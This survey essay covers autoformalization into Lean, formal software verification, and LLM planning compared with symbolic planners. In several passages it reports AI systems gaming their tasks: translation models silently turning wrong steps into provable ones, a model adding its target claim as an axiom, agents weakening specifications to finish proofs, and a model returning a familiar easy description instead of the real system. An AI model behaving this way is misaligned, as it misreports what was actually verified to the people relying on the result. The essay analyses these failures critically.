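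Translating mathematics into formal statements is hard, partly because a formal library's definitions don't always match ordinary usage. In Mathlib, for instance, 1/0 equals 0, so a formula that contains a division can be true in a case where a textbook would call it undefined.

### Three versions of the extreme value theorem

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the sentence "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the number line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, such as all the numbers from 0 to 1 with both ends included. They give three formal versions, and Lean accepts all of them as well formed:

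| Version | Conditions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A | K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K | ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x) |
| B | K is compact, and f is continuous on K | ∃x ∈ K ∀y ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x) |
| C | K is compact and not empty, and f is continuous on K | ∀y ∈ K ∃x ∈ K f(y) ≤ f(x) |

Version A is the theorem. It states that one point x has a value at least as high as every other point's.

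Version B is false because the empty set is compact but contains no point at which a function could reach a maximum. The English sentence also omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, so a word-for-word translation gives B. To get A, a translator has to know that mathematicians take this requirement for granted.

Version C swaps the quantifiers, as in the example of the Swedes' king and mother. It requires only that for each y there is some x where the function's value is at least as high, and y itself is such an x. C is therefore true of any function, and a prover can prove it in one step. Trying to prove each statement would expose the error in B but not the one in C, which is why Mohammad and Sheikh expect errors like C to be the most common in practice.

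### Testing a statement by its consequences

Their method judges a formal statement by what follows from it and what it follows from:

1. A program damages the English sentence in a known way, for example by dropping a condition or swapping two quantifiers.
2. A language model writes test statements that should follow from the original sentence but not from the damaged one, or the other way round.
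3. Another model translates the test statements into Lean.
4. Lean spends up to 30 seconds on each one, trying to prove that it follows from the candidate or that the candidate follows from it.
5. A score measures how far the results match what the English sentence predicts. Candidates with middling scores go to a person for review.

One candidate concerned the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, which roughly means that small changes in input produce small changes in output to the same degree across the whole interval. The candidate omitted the word "closed". A test statement applied it to 1/x on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. That function is continuous but climbs without limit near 0, so the candidate falsely implied that it is uniformly continuous.

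Mohammad and Sheikh tried several methods on about 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements. Each method wrongly flagged about 2 or 3 per cent of the faithful pairs.

| Method | Unfaithful statements caught |
|---|---|
| Lean rejects the statement as ill formed | 11.4% |
| A prover can't prove the statement | 41.2% |
| A model translates it back into English and compares | 58.9% |
| A language model judges whether the two match | 63.3% |
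| Test statements | 89.6% |

These results probably overstate the method's performance, because fixed rules produced the unfaithful statements and introduced the same kinds of errors that the test statements are designed to detect. On 384 translations produced by a language model, the method's agreement with experts was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language-model judge scored 0.58, and agreement between two experts was 0.81. When Mohammad and Sheikh used the scores to choose among four candidate translations, and to prompt the model again if all four were poor, the share of unfaithful results fell from 19.4 to 10.3 per cent.

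The method's definition of faithfulness has a serious gap, though. Mohammad and Sheikh count a candidate as faithful if Lean can prove it equivalent to a correct version. But any two provable statements are equivalent in this sense, because a provable statement follows from any other statement. Versions A and C are both provable, so C would count as faithful. In practice, the method can distinguish A from C only while the proof search is too weak to prove the test statements outright. Mohammad and Sheikh expect a stronger prover to improve the results, but for true statements it could make them worse.

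They also describe an error that they think test statements can't detect. The sentence was "Every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective", and the translation had "monoid" in place of "group". A group is a set with an operation that one can always undo, while a monoid's operation may not be reversible. The statement is false for monoids, so a prover could have refuted the translation. For example, the words written with the letters a and b form a monoid whose operation is joining words end to end. Mapping each word to its length is a homomorphism, because joining words adds their lengths. Only the empty word has length 0, so the kernel is trivial, but "ab" and "ba" both have length 2, so the map isn't injective.

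### Why wrong steps fare worse

Mathematicians and students also want to check reasoning that may be wrong, and a good translation of a false step should be false. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests this without reference translations, using 12,784 reasoning steps from solutions that people had checked and found free of errors. For each step, a language model wrote a slightly altered version meant to be wrong. Each system under test translated both versions, and a separate prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the translation of a wrong step could be proved, the system had silently corrected the step, and if the translation of a right step was refuted, the system had introduced an error.

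One altered step goes from 3^x = 5 to 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, since 3^(x+2) is 9 times 3^x. Kimina, a specialised translation model, made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any conclusion follows from an impossible premise, so Lean would accept a proof of the false step. Given the original step with 45, Kimina correctly made x a real number.

All four specialised models tested often corrected wrong steps silently. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, did this most on the three harder problem sets. The four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it much less, although they had no special training in translation. Cornish and colleagues suggest that the specialised models do this because their training rewards Lean statements that turn out to be provable. That seems likely, and such training prepares a model poorly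 for checking work.

Three language models judged 97.8 per cent of the altered steps to be wrong, as intended, and people who checked a sample agreed with one of the models 95.9 per cent of the time. But the test misses any translation error that leaves the truth of the statement unchanged. For example, a system that wrote 0 = 0 for every right step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one would get a perfect score.

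Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, built a system for a linear algebra course at Berkeley in which students write proofs in ordinary language. Language models split each proof into steps, translate the steps into Lean and try to prove each one, and the students get the results in English. Over 23 sessions, experts compared the Lean versions with the students' originals and found that the system had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2 per cent) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19 per cent).

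One of the two main causes of unfaithful translations was the loop that repairs Lean code, which affected only incorrect steps. Suppose M is a matrix with three rows and two columns. One can't multiply M by itself, but one can multiply its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns swapped) by M. A student who forgets the transpose has made a small mistake that a teacher would recognise. In Lean, however, the product of M with itself is ill formed rather than merely wrong, so no statement containing it will compile. The model received the error message and revised the statement until it compiled, which meant adding the missing transpose. It was told to keep the student's meaning even when the student was wrong, but the loop let it stop only once it had fixed the mistake. This caused twelve unfaithful translations. Such a step may have no faithful Lean statement, and the system would do better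 to show the student the error message.

The other main cause was vague or trivial steps, which the model turned into stronger claims than the student had made. LeanSide helped by showing students, in English, how it had interpreted every step. The students' judgements matched the experts' on 83 per cent of the unfaithful steps and 87 per cent of the faithful ones.

Stronger models are better at reviewing a translation but still miss many errors. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, asked eight models to match 460 mathematical statements with their Lean versions phrase by phrase. GPT-6 Astra, the best at locating errors, correctly judged whether a whole statement was faithful about 93 per cent of the time, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every error in only 34.3 per cent of the faulty statements, and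 in 4.5 per cent of those with two or more errors. Fixing only the errors it reported would therefore often leave a statement wrong.

One faulty translation is of a statement from Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, which explains early on that F stands for either the real or the complex numbers. The Lean version in a widely used benchmark covered only the complex numbers, and the experts who had compiled the benchmark accepted it. Mathlib's definition of the complex numbers can't settle what an author means by F. Feng and colleagues withheld the surrounding text, so that some translations could be right or wrong depending on the missing explanation. GPT-6 Astra noticed this in only 28.2 per cent of those cases.

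### What Lean certifies about Fermat's Last Theorem

These errors do less harm when the statement is short and well known and the hard part is the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. In 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked version. According to Anthropic, it took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean.

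Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument. Dozens of copies worked in parallel from a shared graph of the theorems still to prove and the dependencies between them. An earlier attempt without the graph failed because the copies lost track of the project. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, gave only occasional instructions, such as which theorem to prove soon. Lean checked every step, and the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

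To trust the result, a reader has to trust Lean and check the axioms and the final statement, but doesn't have to read the 13 million lines. The axioms need checking because a model could add what it was supposed to prove as an axiom, as GPT-5 did with the medals. Claude's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A separate program confirmed that the final statement matches the one already in Mathlib.

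The intermediate statements need less checking, because if Claude had stated one too weakly, Lean would have rejected any later step that needed the stronger version. An unfaithful intermediate theorem becomes dangerous when somebody else uses it because of its name or English description. This could happen soon, since Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate effort to formalize the theorem, considers such work robust enough for others to build on.

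The library seldom contains a statement of a new result, so someone has to write one and may have to define new concepts for it. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture with a system that ran an Anthropic model. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean certified the proof, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that human experts had read and understood it. Their reading was more than a second check of the logic, because Lean can't certify that a formal statement is the conjecture people had been trying to prove.

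Models now also write Lean while still looking for a proof. Anthropic reports that Claude has formalized many of its recent results while proving them, and that it seems to use the partial proofs to test whether an idea works, much as it runs numerical simulations.

### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Programs resemble mathematics in that every instruction has an exact definition, so one can write a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do, and try to prove that the program meets it. This used to be impractical. Experts needed years to verify the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because writing proofs is an unusually safe use for them. If a model writes nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again.

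The prediction has held up well. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test program passes data to a library. They show that the program will exit normally for any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if a condition is false). Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

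The libraries' existing fuzz tests already set the expected outcome, so neither Claude nor anyone at Anthropic had to work out what each library was for. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted these tests into formal specifications, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs. "Doesn't crash" means much the same for every program, so there was little room for a wrong translation.

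Such a specification is also weak. A library that unpacks compressed files could return an empty file every time and still pass, as long as it never crashed and the test contained no assertion about the output. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. In those cases the proof is about the repaired program, and a proof that it doesn't crash wouldn't show whether a repair had changed what the library does. Anthropic has published the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited others to check them.

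The proofs also assume a formal model of the computer, with a RISC-V processor, a simplified Linux, a fixed amount of memory and one thread of execution. People can check whether the processor model matches real chips only by testing the chips. Mathematics has no counterpart to this assumption, because a symbol such as IsCompact only has to match a definition.

A program that has been proved correct can still have bugs in code that the proof doesn't cover. The blog kirancodes.me describes an experiment in which its author used Claude to attack lean-zip, a version of the compression program zlib that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application code. They exposed two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, one of them in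 the runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. This is a good result for the proofs, but users of lean-zip also run the code that nobody verified.

### A correct proof of the wrong specification

Most software has to do more than avoid crashing, so somebody must write down what it should do. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of numbers, and a model writes the specification that no number may occur twice in the output. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof assistant will accept a proof that it does.

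The model could add that the output must contain the same numbers as the input: ∀x (x ∈ output ↔ x ∈ input). That rules out the empty list. But the model would then have decided, without asking the user, that 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 and not 1, 3, 4. The output could still be 4, 3, 2, 1, because the specification doesn't constrain order. One can find gaps like these by looking for a bad program that satisfies the specification. Most users could spot the problem if somebody showed them the program's output.

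Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement instead of looking for the bug. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the warning, but Cornish and colleagues' results support it. Tolmach and Klaus also point out that a model often writes its own formal description of a program and proves things about the description. If the description leaves out a way the program can fail, the proof is still valid for the description but not for the program.

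Their example is Etcd, a database that large computer systems use to coordinate their servers. Etcd's own servers use a published method called Raft to agree on a common record. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of Etcd's version of Raft, it returned essentially the one in the appendix to the original Raft paper. The description passed every check but matched little of Etcd's code. In the researchers' tests, descriptions by leading models scored near 100 per cent on syntax but only about 46 per cent on agreement with the real code. These failures resemble DeepSeek-R1's with the medals, since Claude also produced something familiar that made the task easy.

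Anthropic and Theorem avoided this by proving properties of the compiled instructions themselves. Google DeepMind did the same for Signal, the encrypted messaging service, with properties that are much harder to state than "doesn't crash". One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's keys today can't read yesterday's messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes such specifications under human guidance. Other agents then search for proofs without supervision. Lean accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification, so an agent can't weaken the statement to finish its work.

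The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to take on trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. That is only one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to read carefully. An error in them would do more damage than an error in the proofs, because Lean would not catch it.

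In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The label fits both the 123 libraries and Signal, although the proofs for the libraries rule out crashes and those for Signal concern who can read a message. A buyer who sees only the label can't tell which kind of property was proved.

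A proof also can't show that a specification is the right one. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, argues that whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on how the software interacts with the outside world, which a better programming language can't settle. Engineers could prove that a dialysis machine keeps its fluid between 33 and 40 °C inclusive, but only medical evidence can show whether 33 °C is safe for the patient.

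## Does a separate solver still help?

In 2023, researchers attached solvers and planners to language models to find answers, because the models were bad at finding them. Models have improved so much since then that this reason may no longer hold. But a symbolic program can also explain an answer, save computation, or check what a model has written, which is all a proof assistant has to do. A system may need it for only one of these jobs.

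### Planning without a planner

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan, and a year later the evidence still supported that claim. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 planning tasks in PDDL. The best two models each solved 59 tasks (63.4 per cent), while the symbolic planner Fast Downward solved 91.

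In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used newer models and much harder tasks. They took eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks of each kind, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The largest block-stacking tasks had 477 blocks. Each model received the domain and problem files, two solved examples of other kinds of task, and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. Three symbolic planners, two of them winners at the 2023 competition, had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.

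The table shows how many tasks the best symbolic planner, Scorpion Maidu, and two of the models each solved. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replaced all the names in the files.

| Kind of task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 21 | 31 | 12 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 38 | 40 | 33 |
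| Floortile (painting tiles with robots) | 21 | 25 | 10 | 18 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (coordinating planetary rovers) | 31 | 16 | 14 | 15 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 7 |
| Spanner (fetching spanners to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 27 | 34 | 21 |
| All 360 tasks | 234 | 245 | 205 | 231 | 152 |

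With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, about the same as LAMA (204), a common baseline planner. GPT-4.1 had solved only 20, and GPT-3.5 none. The claim that language models can't plan is therefore out of date, at least when any valid plan is acceptable.

Gemini's lead depends on the choice of tasks. Without Childsnack, the planner would lead 211 to 201. The two also fail on different kinds of tasks, which is more informative. The models did best where a plan repeats the same few actions many times, while the planner solved almost twice as many Rovers tasks as Gemini. Someone who knew in advance which of the two to use for each kind of task would have solved 279 tasks.

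The models in this test only had to solve the tasks, which arrived in PDDL with the predicates and rules already written. In LLM+P, by contrast, GPT-4 wrote the problem file and Fast Downward found the moves. Models have improved at translation too. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, had six models translate goals that video game testers had written in informal English, and each got more than 92 per cent right. A goal is only one part of a problem file, though, and the testers' ambiguous wording caused some of the errors.

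### Replacing the names with random strings

Replacing the names in a planning task with random ones makes no difference to a symbolic planner, but it does affect language models. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 231 tasks with random names and 245 with the original ones, a loss of only 6 per cent. GPT-5 lost 26 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 41 per cent, while GPT-4.1 solved none of the renamed tasks.

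Weaker models thus seem to rely heavily on what the words suggest. *EvoPlan* (2026) reports a similar pattern for block stacking. After renaming, models solved no problems when they planned directly, while a system combining the open model Qwen3-32B with an evolutionary search solved 74 to 79 per cent, down from 99.7 per cent before.

Gemini's success on the renamed puzzles does not seem to come from recognising them. Its reasoning shows that it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, and never the other four. If memory explained its success, renaming should have hurt it less on the four it recognised, but its score fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 for the recognised kinds and from 141 for the others. Its Transport score rose from 30 to 34, which suggests that differences of a few tasks are partly chance.

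Some of the loss may also have little to do with meaning, because long random strings are harder to copy and keep track of than words. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. On these tasks, Gemini came close to working as a symbol system in Harnad's sense. This does not show whether "truck" refers to trucks when the model sees the word.

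### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues write that symbolic planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be as short as possible. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often solved block-stacking tasks by putting every block on the table and building the goal from scratch, which is valid but can waste many moves. Plan quality matters to a delivery company, for example, because it usually wants the cheapest route.

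Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found an apparent exception in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig particular blocks out of tall towers and stack them, and it found shortest plans for problems with more than 100 goal blocks. The planner LAMA had difficulty at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved no problems within the 60-second limit.

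These tasks have an easy recipe, however. Each goal block stood in a tower of its own, and the lowest block of the goal tower was already on the table. The length of a shortest plan is then

2 × (number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

In one task, block b3 had to go on b16. Seven blocks lay on b3 and three on b16, so the shortest plan has 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions. Clearing the towers and then stacking the goal blocks gives a plan of this length without searching, but a general planner has no such recipe and must search. When two goal blocks shared a tower, Gemini found a valid plan about 58 per cent of the time, but a shortest one only 10 per cent of the time. Even on the easier version, Bohnet and colleagues report that it found a shortest plan 21 per cent of the time, which fits badly with their statement that the model tracks the optimum with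 near-perfect precision.

A model's plan also comes with no proof that it is the shortest. To find optimal plans, *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) uses A*, a search method that explores states in order of the cost so far plus an estimate of the cost remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns a lowest-cost plan. Testing can't establish that the estimate is never too high, because this has to hold in every state of every task.

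For a lift, one such estimate is 2 × (passengers waiting) + (passengers aboard) + (other floors the lift still has to visit). Suppose the lift is on floor 1, Anna is waiting on floor 2, Ben is aboard, and both are going to floor 5. The estimate is 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The plan takes five actions: go to floor 2, let Anna board, go to floor 5, let Anna out and let Ben out. The estimate is zero when everyone has arrived, and no action lowers it by more than one, so no plan can be shorter than the estimate.

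Experts used to design estimates like this by hand. In LeanPlan, GPT-5.6 Sol writes one for each kind of task as a Lean program, together with a proof that it is never too high, and revises both after trying them on small tasks. Lean checks the proof. A* with these estimates found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, many of them far larger than the ones used for revision. Scorpion, a leading planner for such problems, solved 221. On 270 tasks of three new kinds, which the researchers had not published beforehand, A* with the estimates solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51.

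Both planners left most of the tasks unsolved, so this is far from solving optimal planning in general. But the gain came from using a strong model to improve a symbolic search, not to replace it. Sutton's bitter lesson is about knowledge that people build in by hand, whereas here a model supplied the knowledge.

### Checking

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to produce a valid plan in 115 of its 360 attempts. VAL identified these failures, so a user could have discarded them and kept 245 plans that were certain to work according to the PDDL files. Without VAL, the user would have had to guess which plans were valid. The experiment refutes the title of Kambhampati and colleagues' paper, but it also follows the design the paper proposes, with only one round of checking.

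Checking is still necessary as models improve, because even when a model is right 95 per cent of the time, the user can't be sure that any given answer is correct. Checking plans is also easy, since the validator VAL only has to go through the plan's actions in order.

Checkers can also help train models. In Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026), *Training the Orchestrator*, a language model turns an English description into PDDL, a planner looks for a plan and a validator checks it. After a failure, the system picks one of 21 repair routines. A large commercial model previously made that choice each time. The researchers trained a small model to make it instead, using only past runs that ended in a plan the validator accepted. The cost of choosing routines fell from $0.18 to $0.004 per task, and the system solved at least as many tasks as it did with GPT-5-mini choosing.

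A validator checks the plan against the file, though, and the file can be wrong. While developing LeanPlan, Pereira and colleagues found that one of the competition's tasks placed a robot on a tile and also listed that tile as clear, so a second robot could move onto it. VAL would have accepted a plan that put both robots there. When a model writes the file, as it does in the repair system, the validator can't check whether the file describes what the user wanted.

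### Saving computation

Symbolic planners can solve some of the 360 tasks within seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of GPU memory, and Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. For a task that both can solve, the planner is clearly the better choice.

A model can also write a program once, which then solves tasks without the model. *GenePlan* (Murray, Dervovic and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write and improve a Python planner for each kind of task. The planners scored 0.91 on a measure that rewards short plans, close to the 0.93 of the leading symbolic planners, and took about half a second per task. Writing each planner cost $1.82 on average. Prompting a model to reason through every task separately scored 0.64.

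The savings matter most on small devices. Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with 8 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chip. It can run Phi-4-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. Before the model sees a question, a small program called a router decides where to send it:

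1. The router replaces each word or sign with one of 12 labels, so that "calculate 4 + 3" becomes command, number, operator, number.
2. It compares the sequence with patterns that it has learned from 40 labelled questions and from Phi-4-mini's own yes-or-no judgments.
3. Arithmetic, algebra and logic go to three exact solvers, and word problems go to Phi-4-mini.

The test had 25 questions of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the router and three other ways of using Phi-4-mini. A token limit restricts how much the model can write on a word problem.

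| System | Arithmetic | Algebra | Logic | Word problems | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router, 512 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 98.3 |
| Router, 30 tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 12 | 78.0 |
| Model writes a Python program | 96 | 88 | 16 | 88 | 72.0 |
| Model chooses among the same solvers | 95 | 76 | 59 | 5 | 58.7 |
| Model alone | 48 | 40 | 53 | 8 | 37.3 |

The solvers helped this small model a great deal, but only when they received the right input. When the model had to call the same solvers itself, it often didn't call the logic solver or sent the algebra solver a garbled request. In the router, ordinary code extracts the equations and turns sentences such as "Felix is a cat" into facts. This works because the logic questions follow fixed sentence patterns. Logic questions account for 21 of the 26 points in the router's lead over the best rival, so the lead could be much smaller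 on a test with freely worded logic questions.

Sadhu and colleagues also report that the router is 8.8 times as fast as the program-writing approach and uses 2.8 times less energy, but those figures are for the 30-token version, which got only 78.0 per cent right. The accurate version used more energy per question than the program-writing approach (141 milliwatt-hours against 95), because the model takes over two minutes on a word problem. The router does save energy on the other three kinds of question, because the solvers answer in 1 to 11 milliseconds.

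An earlier version with hand-written routing got only one question wrong. Allan has 40 cannolis and twice as much corn, then buys 60 more cannolis and "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". The model took the number of cannolis to be 100, Allan's new total, and answered 240. The expected answer, 200, uses the 60 that Allan bought. In explaining the error, Sadhu and colleagues say the number should be the original 40, but that would give 180. An exact solver would have computed the answer correctly for any of these three numbers.

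### Puzzles with hidden rules

In planning, the rules are given in the file, but ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles for AI systems, tests whether a system can work out the rules itself. Each puzzle has a different rule. It shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after the rule is applied, and the system has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built AlexNot, a system with no neural network. It searches for short programs that turn the "before" grids into the "after" grids by varying promising programs and keeping the better ones. Hand-written routines that look for common patterns guide the search. AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. ARC Prize (2025), the organiser of the yearly contest, lists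 the second and third places at 16.53 and 12.64 per cent, though on a different, private set of puzzles.

AlexNot and NVARC together scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. NVARC, a neural system, had won in 2025 with 24.03 per cent. The two scores may come from different puzzles, so we can't attribute the whole difference to AlexNot. Case and Danger offer AlexNot as evidence that a symbolic search can solve some problems with very little computation and add to what a network can do. They don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

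Scores in the contest have since risen far above those of both systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent and that the winner reached 91.25. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, in which copies of a language model write programs that transform the grids and test them. AlexNot's search also proposes programs and runs them on the examples. The main difference is that a language model proposes much better programs. The result therefore favours using a neural network to find the rule and a symbolic program to state and test it. However, Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together, so it is unclear how much the testing added.

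ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (July 2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the moves so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 13 per cent on the public games without this method and 95 per cent with it. The comparison somewhat favours the method, because the researchers reran games that had gone badly, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. That can hardly account for an 82-point gap, but the method changed more than one thing, so the program may not be responsible for the whole gain.

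By September a newer model needed less help. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a private set of games, using a standard setup that let it keep notes. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra keeps a compact symbolic record of each game, such as the lengths of its moving parts, and calls this vindication. The notes support his view that explicit symbols help with reasoning, but they are weaker evidence for a separate solver, because the network itself reads them and works out what follows. Olausson and colleagues' test of removing the solver can't be run here, since no solver processes the notes.

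### Explaining

A symbolic system's answer comes with the steps that produced it, so anyone can read the program that AlexNot found for a puzzle and see why it coloured a square blue. A language model's explanation of its reasoning, however, may not reflect how it reached its answer. On the contract questions, models often gave labels that didn't follow from the formulas they had written.

But readable steps are not necessarily a useful explanation. A plan for a lift with hundreds of passengers may have more than a thousand actions, and a building manager couldn't learn from a list of them why the lift skipped a floor. LeanPlan comes closer because the estimate shows why no shorter plan exists: every waiting passenger has to board and leave, and the lift has to stop at every floor where someone gets on or off. People could follow that argument without reading the proof, but a user study would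 have to test whether it helps them notice a mistake in the file.
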